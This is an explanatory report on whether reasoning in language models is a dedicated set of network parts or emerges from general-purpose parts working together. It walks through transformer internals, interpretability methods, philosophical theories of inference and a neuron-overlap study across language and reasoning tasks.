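# Is Reasoning in Language Models a Separate Faculty or Internal Coordination?

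## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Current models answer questions, write software and solve competition mathematics by repeating that operation. Much of their output looks reasoned, with premises, intermediate steps and a conclusion that follows from them. Researchers disagree about what inside the network produces this apparent reasoning.

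Here, reasoning means reaching a conclusion that the input implies but does not state, though what the word should mean is a separate philosophical question. One view is that reasoning is a separate faculty, meaning a set of network parts that many reasoning tasks share, that other tasks use little, and whose loss harms reasoning much more than other abilities. The rival view is that reasoning comes from internal coordination, meaning that general-purpose parts produce inferences through their combined and mutually consistent activity, with no part reserved for reasoning. Other researchers attribute reasoning to the steps a model writes before its answer, and some hold that models repeat learned patterns and do not reason.

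Under these definitions, the two views predict different effects from damaging a model. If reasoning is a separate faculty, disabling it should leave a model that fails at puzzles and proofs but can still translate, summarise and recall capital cities. If reasoning comes from internal coordination, any damage severe enough to impair it should also impair many other abilities.

This report uses the prompt "Ana is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cy; who is tallest?" as an example throughout. The answer is Ana, but the prompt contains no comparison of Ana with Cy. To answer correctly, a language model has to combine the two comparisons or produce the same answer without combining them.

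### One pass through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. An embedding table then turns each number into a vector, a long list of values learned in training that roughly encodes what the token might mean.

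That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks internally, write the work of a layer as a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step, it comes to this:

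*stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output*

At any depth, the stream equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier parts have added, so a head in layer 3 can directly affect a neuron in layer 20. The numbers the network computes at a given layer and position are called activations, and the information they carry is called a representation.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three shorter vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position by the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the products into weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream. In the example, a head working at the second "Ben" might put most of its weight on the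 first "Ben", where the stream may already contain the information that Ana is taller. The model could combine the two comparisons at that point.

Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. A block uses a matrix to turn the stream into a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each number (in the original design, it sets negative numbers to zero), and uses a second matrix to shrink the list back to the width of the stream. Each entry in the long list is a neuron, and an active neuron adds its own fixed direction to the stream. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and feed-forward blocks as often transforming it and retrieving facts. This division is loose. Single neurons frequently respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for directions in the activations that involve many neurons.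 A "part" of the network may therefore be a head, a whole block, a neuron or a direction, and a claim that no part is reserved for reasoning can be true at one of these scales and false at another.

Heads cannot use information from later positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. After the final layer, a matrix converts the stream at that position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program turns these scores into probabilities and, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes, either takes the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. For the puzzle, a researcher can measure the outcome as the score for "Ana" minus the score for "Cy".

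No part of this design is specifically for reasoning. Every layer has the same structure, and any differences between heads come from training. This does not prove that reasoning is internal coordination, because training can make identical parts specialise. If there is a separate faculty, it formed during training without anyone designing it.

### Written steps as further passes

After the program chooses a token, it appends it to the text and runs the network again. A single pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however hard the question. A chain of thought, the steps a model writes before its final answer, allows more of these operations. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, points out that each extra token gives the model another pass through all its layers.

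Writing a result down makes it available to layers that could not otherwise use it. An attention head reads earlier positions at its own depth, so a result that first appears in layer 30 cannot reach layer 5 of a later position through the activations. It can reach that layer as text, because a written token enters at the first layer. If the model writes "Ana is taller than Cy", the missing comparison becomes part of the input, and every layer of the next pass can use it.

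Latent reasoning consists of steps that a model carries out in its activations and does not write down. Pan and colleagues call latent reasoning implicit and written reasoning explicit. The two can occur together, because every written token is the output of a forward pass that may contain several latent steps. A correct answer after a page of working could therefore have been produced in different ways. The model may have used intermediate results it had written down, the additional passes may have helped regardless of what the words were, or the first pass may already have contained the answer.

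### Base models and reasoning models

A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text. The developer gives it a very large amount of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers in its matrices, so that the token that comes next in the text gets a higher probability. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, this training doesn't need examples annotated for a particular task, which is why developers can use so much text. A base model given the question about Ana may well answer it, but it may also continue with a second riddle, since riddles often come in lists.

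Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and often on human ratings of its answers. A reasoning model goes through another stage of training, which usually rewards correct answers, and learns to write a long chain of thought before it responds. Typically, the model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This reward depends on the final answer, so it does not by itself require the written steps to have determined that answer.

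A base model will also write a chain of thought if the prompt contains worked examples, so a chain of thought does not prove that a model has had this extra stage of training. The extra stage normally changes only the weights, not the architecture. Researchers can therefore compare a reasoning model with its base model part by part, which matters for the dispute over whether the training adds an ability or organises existing ones.

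### Four tools and what each can prove

A researcher with access to a network's weights can record any activation and study it with a probe. The researcher can also alter any activation during a forward pass, using ablation, patching or steering vectors.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read information from activations. Suppose she records the activations at the final position of the stream for thousands of three-person puzzles and trains a probe to predict whether the first person named is taller than the last. Success on new puzzles suggests that the activations contain that information, but a powerful classifier might work out the relation from the separate comparisons or fit noise. Barez and colleagues recommend keeping the probe simple and training a second one on random labels. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much of the success comes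 from the representation.

A probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe detects. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never read it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models, treats "what information is present?" and "what information is used?" as separate questions that need separate methods. A failed probe also proves little, because the information may be present in a form the classifier is too simple to read. Showing that the network uses the information requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

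Ablation does this by removing or neutralising a part, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average value. A fall in accuracy suggests that the part was necessary. But almost any removal makes a network somewhat worse, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare each ablation with the removal of a random set of parts of the same size and type. They subtract the accuracy after the targeted ablation from the accuracy after the random one, then divide by the intact model's accuracy. For example, if a model solved 90% of puzzles when intact, 80% after the random removal and 30% after the targeted one, the necessity score would be (80 − 30) / 90, or about 0.56.

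Li and Subramani apply the measure to circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that suffice for a given task. They also require a circuit to be consistent, meaning that largely the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that removing it hurts its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. A reasoning faculty would have to meet versions of both requirements at a larger scale. Its parts would have to recur across many kinds of reasoning problem and matter little to anything else. High necessity alone is weak evidence for such a faculty, because a part that every task needs will also be necessary for puzzles.

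The opposite result is also ambiguous. Barez and colleagues warn that networks often store the same information in several places, so a model may still answer correctly after a researcher removes something it normally uses.

Patching disrupts the model less than deleting an activation, because it replaces the activation with one from another input. A researcher might run the model on the original puzzle and on a reversed one, "Cy is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Ana", then copy one head's output from the first run into the second. If the answer moves from Cy back towards Ana, that head carries information that affects the choice. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying matters. Copying from the original run into the reversed one tests which activations are sufficient to restore the original answer, and copying the other way tests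 which are necessary to keep it.

A successful patch does not show that the patched activation is the only cause. A patch can also fail when the activation matters, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists a redundant circuit elsewhere and a copied value that is incompatible with its new surroundings among the possible reasons. A more specific difficulty for the coordination view is that even a long list of single patches can identify the parts involved but miss how they work together. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) consider a case where replacing one head's output raises a score by 0.5, and ask whether it would still add 0.5 if an earlier head had also changed. Finding out takes four runs. In the first two, the researcher keeps the earlier head's output normal and measures the score with the later head normal and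 then replaced. In the other two, she changes the earlier head and makes the same comparison, holding the later head at its normal output in one run and replacing it in the other. If the effect of the replacement differs between the pairs, the heads interact. Patching one place at a time generally leaves out the second pair.

A steering vector is a direction added to activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. Researchers often compute one by averaging the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. The researcher could take the average for puzzles where the last person named is tallest, subtract the average for puzzles where the first person named is tallest, and add the result to the stream while the model processes the question about Ana. If the model now answers "Cy", the direction causally influences the answer.

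This does not show that the vector has rewritten the order of heights. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) proposes a stricter test, in which an edit counts as changing the model's internal state only if later computation uses the new value according to its meaning. An easy way to test this here is to keep the edit and ask who is shortest. A model working from a reversed order should answer "Ana", while a model that the vector has only pushed towards the last name in the list will answer "Cy" to both questions.

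No single tool is enough to identify a mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* requires four results to establish a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on examples that were not used to find the circuit.

### Ana, Ben and Cy on each view

If reasoning is a separate faculty, attention heads send the two comparisons to a set of parts that also works on syllogisms and sums, and those parts produce the ranking. Without those parts, the model could still output that Ana is taller than Ben but not who is tallest.

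On the coordination view, "Ana" gets the highest score because the contributions of several ordinary components favor the same answer. These components include attention heads that track names, neurons that respond to comparative adjectives, and heads that copy a word into the answer. All of them would be just as active if the model were processing a news story.

If the model reaches its answer through the written steps, the first pass need not contain a ranking. The model writes that Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cy, so Ana is taller than Cy, and a later pass takes the answer from that text. Blocking access to those words should then make a correct answer less likely.

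A learned pattern could be very simple. Ana is the first person named and the only one whose name never follows "than". A model that had learned either regularity from similar riddles would answer correctly without comparing anyone's height. Changing the prompt to "Cy is shorter than Ben, Ben is shorter than Ana" keeps the facts the same, but both rules then give the wrong answer, Cy.

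## What counts as reasoning

A model can answer "Ana" by any of the routes just described, and a reader cannot tell from the answer alone which one it took. Whether a route counts as reasoning depends on what reasoning is, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about that even for humans. Most of their accounts were not written with language models in mind, but each implies something about what a researcher would have to find inside a network to show that it reasons. Some of these accounts fit a separate faculty better than internal coordination.

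### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Someone wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night and concludes that the streets are wet. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) asks what makes this an inference and not just one thought following another. Under his taking condition, a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it for that reason. To show that causation is not enough, he imagines a habitual depressive for whom the thought "I am having so much fun" always directly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The man has not inferred the second thought from the first, because he doesn't take his fun to be evidence of suffering.

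His main argument is that reasoning is something a person does to find out what follows from her beliefs. The condition also explains why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but no ordinary person can see this without the proof in between.

A network would need more than correct answers to meet this condition. *Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way 2016) points out that taking means representing the premises as support, not just treating them in a way that would make sense only if they were support. A network that reliably turns two comparisons into the right name treats them in that way. To represent them as support, it would also need a state that represents the comparisons as settling who is tallest. A researcher could look for this state by training a probe on puzzles that settle the question and puzzles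 that don't, such as "Ana is taller than Ben, Cy is taller than Ben", and then use patching to test whether the state affects the answer. Such a state could be anywhere in the network, and it would be evidence for a separate faculty only if the same parts also produced states like it for syllogisms and sums.

This evidence would not persuade Boghossian. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he reserves the word for transitions that we can hold the thinker responsible for, and he excludes machines because we hold at most their designers, builders or users responsible. That argument rests on how people assign responsibility, so no probe could overturn it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes in the earlier paper, gave a more testable reason for excluding robots in 2007. He argued that they cannot ask themselves whether one proposition is consistent with another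 and let the answer guide what they believe. Reasoning models now write out such questions, and experiments can show whether the answers guide what the model does next.

### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) raises a problem for the taking condition. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but it does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this premise but still not the conclusion, because it has not yet accepted that the conclusion follows from all three. Achilles can add that as a fourth premise, but the same problem recurs with every premise he adds, so the Tortoise never has to accept the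 conclusion.

The usual lesson is that a rule of inference cannot be just another premise. If taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, and that belief works as a premise, the thinker needs another belief to connect it to the conclusion, and so on without end. The same applies to networks. Adding "if Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cy, Ana is tallest" to the prompt gives the model more text, but some operation in its weights still has to produce a name from that text.

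In 2012 Boghossian tried to avoid the first regress by treating inference as following a rule. This led to a second regress, because to follow a rule, a person seems to need to infer what it requires in the case at hand. He was inclined to think that rule-following is a basic notion that can't be analyzed further. By 2018 he thought the regress had solutions. In his view, a thinker can see by intuition that her premises support her conclusion, and this intuition can guide her without a further inference, much as a tennis player's intention to return balls on the left with a backhand guides the stroke.

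Others would drop the condition. Wright (2012) would do so because he agrees that the regress is real. McHugh and Way object that children seem to reason before they have any concept of support. Boghossian replies that children understand the word "so" from early on. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge we think we gain by inference. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) offers a possible replacement, which is that any account of inference should explain why there is a kind of paradox in drawing a conclusion while denying that the premises support it.

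### Following a rule

The philosopher John Broome also defines reasoning by rule-following, but he leaves out of his definition the belief that the premises support the conclusion. In his book *Rationality Through Reasoning*, which he summarises in *Précis* (2016), reasoning is a process in which a person operates on the contents of her attitudes by following a rule. She may also believe that her premises imply her conclusion, but Broome (2016), in *Responses*, denies that this belief makes the process reasoning. He compares this to the fact that human beings are bipeds and have the right to vote, but don't have that right because they have two legs.

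Broome then has to distinguish following a rule from merely behaving in line with one. He describes someone adding up a long column of numbers. The total seems right to her, but she knows it could be wrong, so she adds the column again. Her standard is the answer she would get most often if she repeated the sum several times, and she has no standard if no answer is stable.

Stability is easy to test on a language model. A researcher can run the height puzzle many times, sampling tokens at random, and see whether one name dominates. But stability isn't enough, since a model that always picks the first name is stable. The answer must also seem right, which for Broome involves recognising that it could be wrong and that checking makes sense. The researcher would therefore look for activations that distinguish a question with a right answer from an invitation to pick any name, and that make the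 model more likely to check.

Boghossian objects that a disposition cannot guide anyone. He argues that following a rule explains why we are disposed to conclude that the streets are wet, and a disposition can't explain itself. A circuit that produced the disposition would explain it, but Boghossian could reply that the circuit only causes the answer.

In a third version, from the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, a transition between thoughts is an inference if a rule built into the mind's architecture responds to the thoughts' structure, regardless of their subject, and nothing else intervenes. To reason in this sense, the network would need a mechanism that handles "X is taller than Y, Y is taller than Z" in the same way whatever names replace the letters. This version comes closest to predicting a separate faculty, because one formal rule can apply to many subjects. But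 a network could also contain several copies of the rule, each used for a different subject.

### Whether language models only associate

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, apply these accounts to language models and conclude that if the models think at all, they probably only associate. To test whether a transition between thoughts is associative, they look at what can change it. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk will feel sick at the smell of it even after learning that the real cause was poison. Reasons don't weaken this association, but it can be weakened by extinction (repeated exposure to the smell without the sickness) or counterconditioning (attaching an opposite value to the smell).

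Gottlieb and colleagues then go through the ways of changing what a model does. Further training on text looks like extinction. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop putting "furiously" after "sleep" after enough training on Wikipedia. Training on human ratings looks like counterconditioning. Raising the randomness of the output does not target any particular transition between words. Conversation is the one method that seems to give the model reasons, but they reject it because the weights stay fixed while a user chats. On their view, a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, so nothing the user writes can become a belief, and a reason that the model does not believe cannot be its own reason.

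The argument depends on that claim about weights, which is open to doubt. If a user adds "Correction: Ben is taller than Ana", a capable model will change its answer to Ben. The correction changes the model's activations but not its weights. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs, so they need to explain why activations could not carry such a judgement. If activations can, the new answer looks like a response to a reason.

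### Revising a view

Harman (1984) separates logic from reasoning using cases in which a person's beliefs imply something she has reason to reject. For example, someone may believe that Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cy, and then see that Cy is a head taller than Ana. She should give up one of her two beliefs rather than conclude that Ana is taller than Cy, but logic does not determine which belief to give up. Modus ponens, the principle that "p" and "if p then q" together imply "q", has no exceptions. The corresponding rule of inference does, because sometimes it is better to abandon a premise. People also should not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, since most of it is trivial and would clutter their minds.

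Harman's *Change in View* (1986) identifies the principles of reasoning with principles for revising beliefs and intentions. The two basic principles are to change as little as possible and to make the resulting view as coherent as possible, so that its parts help explain one another. One objection is that some reasoning revises nothing. For example, a mathematician who starts a proof by contradiction supposes something she already rejects. A coherent view can also be false, as some conspiracy theories are.

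This account suits internal coordination best. Coherence is a relation among many beliefs, so whatever produces it has to let many represented facts affect one another, as in networks that settle on the state satisfying the most constraints. To look for evidence of this, a researcher could change the activations to represent Ben as shorter than Cy. The model should now answer that Ben is the shortest, still answer that Ana is the tallest, and still place Paris in France. This result would not rule out a separate faculty, because a dedicated mechanism could also keep beliefs coherent.

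Harman's coherence also differs from internal consistency, which is agreement among the top answers at different layers. A model's top answer could be "Ana" at every layer even if its other answers about the same three people contradict one another.

### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often divide thinking into two kinds. In Daniel Kahneman's version, System 1 is quick and automatic, while System 2 is effortful and needs attention. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), define the second kind more narrowly. It uses working memory, the small store of what a person is currently thinking about, and it lets them suppose something without believing it. It is usually slow, but slowness is not part of the definition. Evans and Stanovich's evidence includes cases where the two kinds conflict. For example, people judging whether an argument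 is valid tend to accept it if they believe its conclusion, especially under time pressure.

Critics reply that the features supposed to separate the two kinds of thinking don't reliably occur together. Boghossian's inference about the wet streets, which he calls "System 1.5", is conscious and voluntary but also quick and nearly effortless. Evans and Stanovich can answer that speed was never the defining feature, but then an observer can't use speed to tell which kind of thinking is going on.

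A language model uses the same layers to give an immediate answer in a single forward pass and to produce each token in a chain of thought. Writing at length therefore does not show that it has a second system for slow thinking, although the text does store intermediate results. Evans and Stanovich's definition would also require the model to keep suppositions apart from facts. Given a list of people in order of height and asked to suppose that Cy is the tallest, it should answer accordingly and afterwards still give the original order. If particular parts of the model handled suppositions across many tasks and did little else, they would look like a separate faculty. If the model could do this only by writing the supposition down, the ability should be attributed to the written steps.

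### Reasons for other people

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber treat reasoning as narrower than inference, which minds carry out constantly with many specialised mechanisms. They use "reasoning" to mean producing reasons to justify oneself and convince others, and evaluating the reasons that others give. They argue that reasoning evolved for these uses, and that this explains why people are lenient with their own arguments and much stricter with other people's, and why groups often solve logic puzzles that most members fail alone. The main difficulties are that people also reason in private, to plan a journey or check a proof, and that claims about what an ability evolved for are hard to test.

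On this account, a model that outputs "Ana" has drawn an inference but has not reasoned. It would reason if it explained why the answer is Ana, or rejected a bad explanation. A researcher would look for parts of the model that assess whether one sentence is a good reason for another, and that the model uses both to argue and to judge arguments. Such parts would form a separate faculty, and losing them should impair the model's judgement of arguments but not its ability to solve the height puzzle.

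The philosopher Robert Brandom offers another social account, in which giving a reason means taking on a commitment and repairing or withdrawing it if it turns out to conflict with other commitments. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* applies this standard to a single answer from the model Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. One answer is weak evidence, because the standard also covers how the speaker responds to objections. The standard concerns conduct, so it does not support either the view that reasoning is a separate faculty or the view that it is internal coordination.

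### Computing a result and using it

Machine learning researchers often want a definition of reasoning that does not depend on whether a network has beliefs. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models do not reason if reasoning means thinking exactly as people do, but that they may if reasoning is a functional process.

The least demanding functional standard depends only on a system's performance, regardless of its internal workings. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, credits models with general reasoning because they regularly make reasonably good inferences across many subjects and do more than repeat memorised text. He describes this bar as not too high. In one example, he asks a model what will happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short.

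Under a stricter version, a system reasons if it computes an intermediate result from its input and then uses that result to reach its conclusion. For the height puzzle, the intermediate result might be the order of the three people. If so, patching in the order from the reversed puzzle should make the model answer Cy. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes how models often follow "smoke" with "fire" because the two words frequently occur together in the training text. This would not count as reasoning if one word leads straight to the other without an intermediate result.

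The objection is that this definition is too broad. A pocket calculator would count as reasoning, because it computes a digit to carry and then uses it. Gottlieb and colleagues raise a similar worry about vision: the visual system has to solve inference problems, yet nobody thinks a person performs inferences when she sees. A defender can accept that calculators reason a little, or require that the ability extend to many subjects. Either way, the definition favours neither a separate faculty nor internal coordination, because the intermediate result could be in parts of the model reserved for reasoning, in general-purpose parts or in the written text.

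| Account | What a researcher would have to find | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Taking condition | A state that represents the premises as support and affects the answer | Neither |
| Rule-following as a disposition | A stable answer, and a tendency to check it | Neither |
| Built-in formal rule | A mechanism that responds to structure, whatever the subject | Faculty, weakly |
| Coherent revision | An edit to one fact that changes the facts depending on it and no others | Coordination |
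| Dual-process theory | A working store, and suppositions kept apart from facts | Faculty, if particular parts do this across tasks |
| Argumentative theory | Parts that assess reasons, both in arguing and in judging | Faculty, for judging arguments only |
| Functional definition | An intermediate result that the answer depends on | Neither |

### How much of the dispute is verbal

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), proposes testing a dispute by dropping the contested word and seeing whether any disagreement is left. Two researchers might agree that a network finds the tallest person by choosing the one name that never follows "than", and agree about when this method will fail. One calls it a trick, while the other calls it reasoning because it always works for a chain of "taller than" statements that links everyone. They disagree only about whether to use the word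 "reasoning", so no disagreement is left once they drop it.

Much of the disagreement between Boghossian and the functional accounts is about terminology. He says he is stipulating the notion of inference that interests him, and he allows that transitions sensitive to content may well account for what we call inference in animals, visual systems and machines. He and a functionalist could agree about every circuit in a model and still disagree about whether it makes inferences. Other writers use the terms differently. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, wants to call what models do "inference" and not "reasoning", while Boghossian denies them inference in his sense. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) objects that the word "reasoning" is stretched too far when it covers written steps that may have no effect on the answer. Whether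 the steps affect the answer is a factual question, but if they don't, whether to call them reasoning is largely a choice.

The choice of definition depends on its purpose, and a definition that suits one purpose can be useless for another. Boghossian wants to explain why we can blame people for reasoning badly, while an engineer may want to know whether a model will handle problems unlike those in its training data. The choice also reflects deeper commitments. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about language models to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition.

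People who accept the stricter functional definition could still disagree about whether the parts of the model that put Ana, Ben and Cy in order belong to a separate faculty, how often the intermediate result exists, and whether the model needs to write it down. Experiments on networks can answer those questions.

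## The case for a separate faculty

Researchers who look for a reasoning faculty in a language model usually take the idea from the study of minds and brains. Its best-known modern source is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which argues that some mental abilities depend on modules. A module handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and has no access to most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Fodor also expected a module to occupy particular brain circuits and to fail in characteristic ways when those circuits are damaged.

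Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but general reasoning was not. Someone deciding what to believe may need any fact she knows, and how plausible a belief is depends on the rest of her beliefs, much as in Harman's account of coherence. A system cut off from most of those beliefs could not reason this way. Fodor also doubted that general reasoning has its own brain circuits, so the classic argument for modules is also an argument against a reasoning module.

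A separate faculty does not have to meet all of Fodor's conditions. In particular, its parts may have access to any information in the network. The evidence that human brains contain such a faculty comes largely from research on language.

### Language and reasoning in the brain

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* describes two rival views of language. The cognitive conception is that language is at least part of the medium in which people think, and the communicative conception is that it only carries thoughts from one mind to another. A reasoning faculty separate from language would be surprising if the cognitive conception is right, but natural if the communicative one is.

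Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, has used brain scans to argue for the communicative conception. *Commentary on "The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension"* (Caplan, 2014) summarises her data as showing two anatomically separate brain systems. One responds to language and is stable across people, over time and across languages. The other, the "multiple-demand" system, becomes active when a task gets harder. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) lists mathematics, inductive reasoning and unfamiliar problems among what engages the multiple-demand system.

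Patients with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, provide stronger evidence than brain scans, which show only which regions are active. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites a 2005 study by Rosemary Varley and colleagues in which patients who had lost most of their grammar could still do arithmetic with nested structure. In 2026, Hope Kean and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about logic from patients with aphasia. People without brain damage can also reason without words. *Seeing inferences* reports that when they draw a conclusion just from watching a scene, the active brain network closely resembles the one for verbal reasoning.

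Difficult tasks of many kinds engage the multiple-demand system, so this evidence does not make it a reasoning faculty. A better candidate is a network that Kean and colleagues described in 2025. According to *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026), that network specialises in abstract formal reasoning and is separate from both the language system and the multiple-demand system. Neuroscientists have not settled on this division. Fedorenko and her co-authors still assign logic, arithmetic and computer code to the multiple-demand system in their 2026 study of language models. Kisako and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the structure of a sentence affected how people processed an arithmetic expression, which suggests some interaction between language and arithmetic processing.

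### What selective damage can prove

To show that the brain handles calculation and grammar in different places, neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which one patient can calculate but cannot form a grammatical sentence, and another, with damage elsewhere, has the opposite problem. The first patient alone would not be enough, because grammar might be harder than calculation, so that damage anywhere would affect it first. Difficulty cannot explain both patients. Researchers can apply the same test to a language model by checking whether ablating one set of parts harms logic and spares grammar, while ablating another set does the reverse.

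Even a double dissociation does not guarantee separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries et al., 2026) describes one that David Plaut and Tim Shallice produced in 1993 in a small neural network that modelled reading and had no such modules. Damage in one place impaired the reading of abstract words more, and damage in another impaired the reading of concrete words more, although the network used both places for both kinds of word.

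Roll and colleagues add that removing a part can put a network into a state it never met in training, so its errors may reflect that unfamiliar state rather than the part's normal job. They treat their results, from 112,426 outputs of five damaged models, as a stress test. Their main experiments used models with about one billion parameters (weights), but when they removed one component from a single layer of a model with seven billion, they detected no symptoms. A large model may therefore have a specialised part and still work almost as well without it.

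### Four domains in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for double dissociations across 46 tasks. They sorted the tasks into four domains by the brain network each should engage. The language tasks include making a verb agree with its subject, and the formal reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic and computer code. Physical reasoning includes judging whether an object will float, and social reasoning includes inferring how someone feels. Many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so the sorting is partly a hypothesis. The researchers tested six models from four model families, with between 24 and 123 billion parameters.

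Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", or "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition". Han and colleagues kept only the pairs for which a model answered both prompts correctly.

They then had to find the neurons that produced the answers. Patching every neuron separately would take far too long, since each model has more than a million of them in its feed-forward blocks. Attribution patching estimates the result of all these patches at once. For the height puzzle, a researcher would run the model on the original prompt and on the reversed one, where Cy is tallest, and record each neuron's activation at the last position. She would then compute a gradient for each neuron, which is the rate at which the score for "Ana" minus the score for "Cy" changes as the neuron's activation changes.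 The estimate multiplies the two:

*attribution = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient*

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the original puzzle and 1 on the reversed one, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the difference in scores. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2, or 0.4. The attribution is near zero if a neuron distinguishes the two puzzles without affecting the answer, or if it affects the answer but is equally active on both.

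Han and colleagues added up these values over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. At those rates, two sets of 2,000 neurons would share about 457 and 117 neurons, respectively. When a clustering program grouped the tasks by overlap alone, its four groups largely matched the four domains.

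Attribution is only an estimate, so Han and colleagues also intervened on the neurons. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a second task, and gave those neurons the activations they would have had on the second task's alternative prompt. They call this ablation, but it is what this report has called patching. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

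| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost within the domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation here. The difference for social reasoning points the same way but is not statistically significant. In one example, Han and colleagues asked a model how a rubber band changes after days in a hot car. With its language neurons set to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. It wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong when its physical reasoning neurons were set to zero instead.

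The pattern might reflect the subject matter of the prompts rather than the reasoning, since social tasks all mention people and physical tasks all mention objects. To address this, Han and colleagues compared the prompts by four measures of similarity in wording and meaning, none of which recovered the four domains as well as neuron overlap did. They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both prompts right in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs, because it usually favoured the same answer for both prompts. Its neurons separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those kinds from one another, although GPT-2 can represent the meanings of social and physical words.

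The comparison shows that the prompts alone do not create the pattern. It is weaker evidence that the neurons do the reasoning, because neurons that only carried a finished answer towards the output would also be missing from a model that had no answer to carry.

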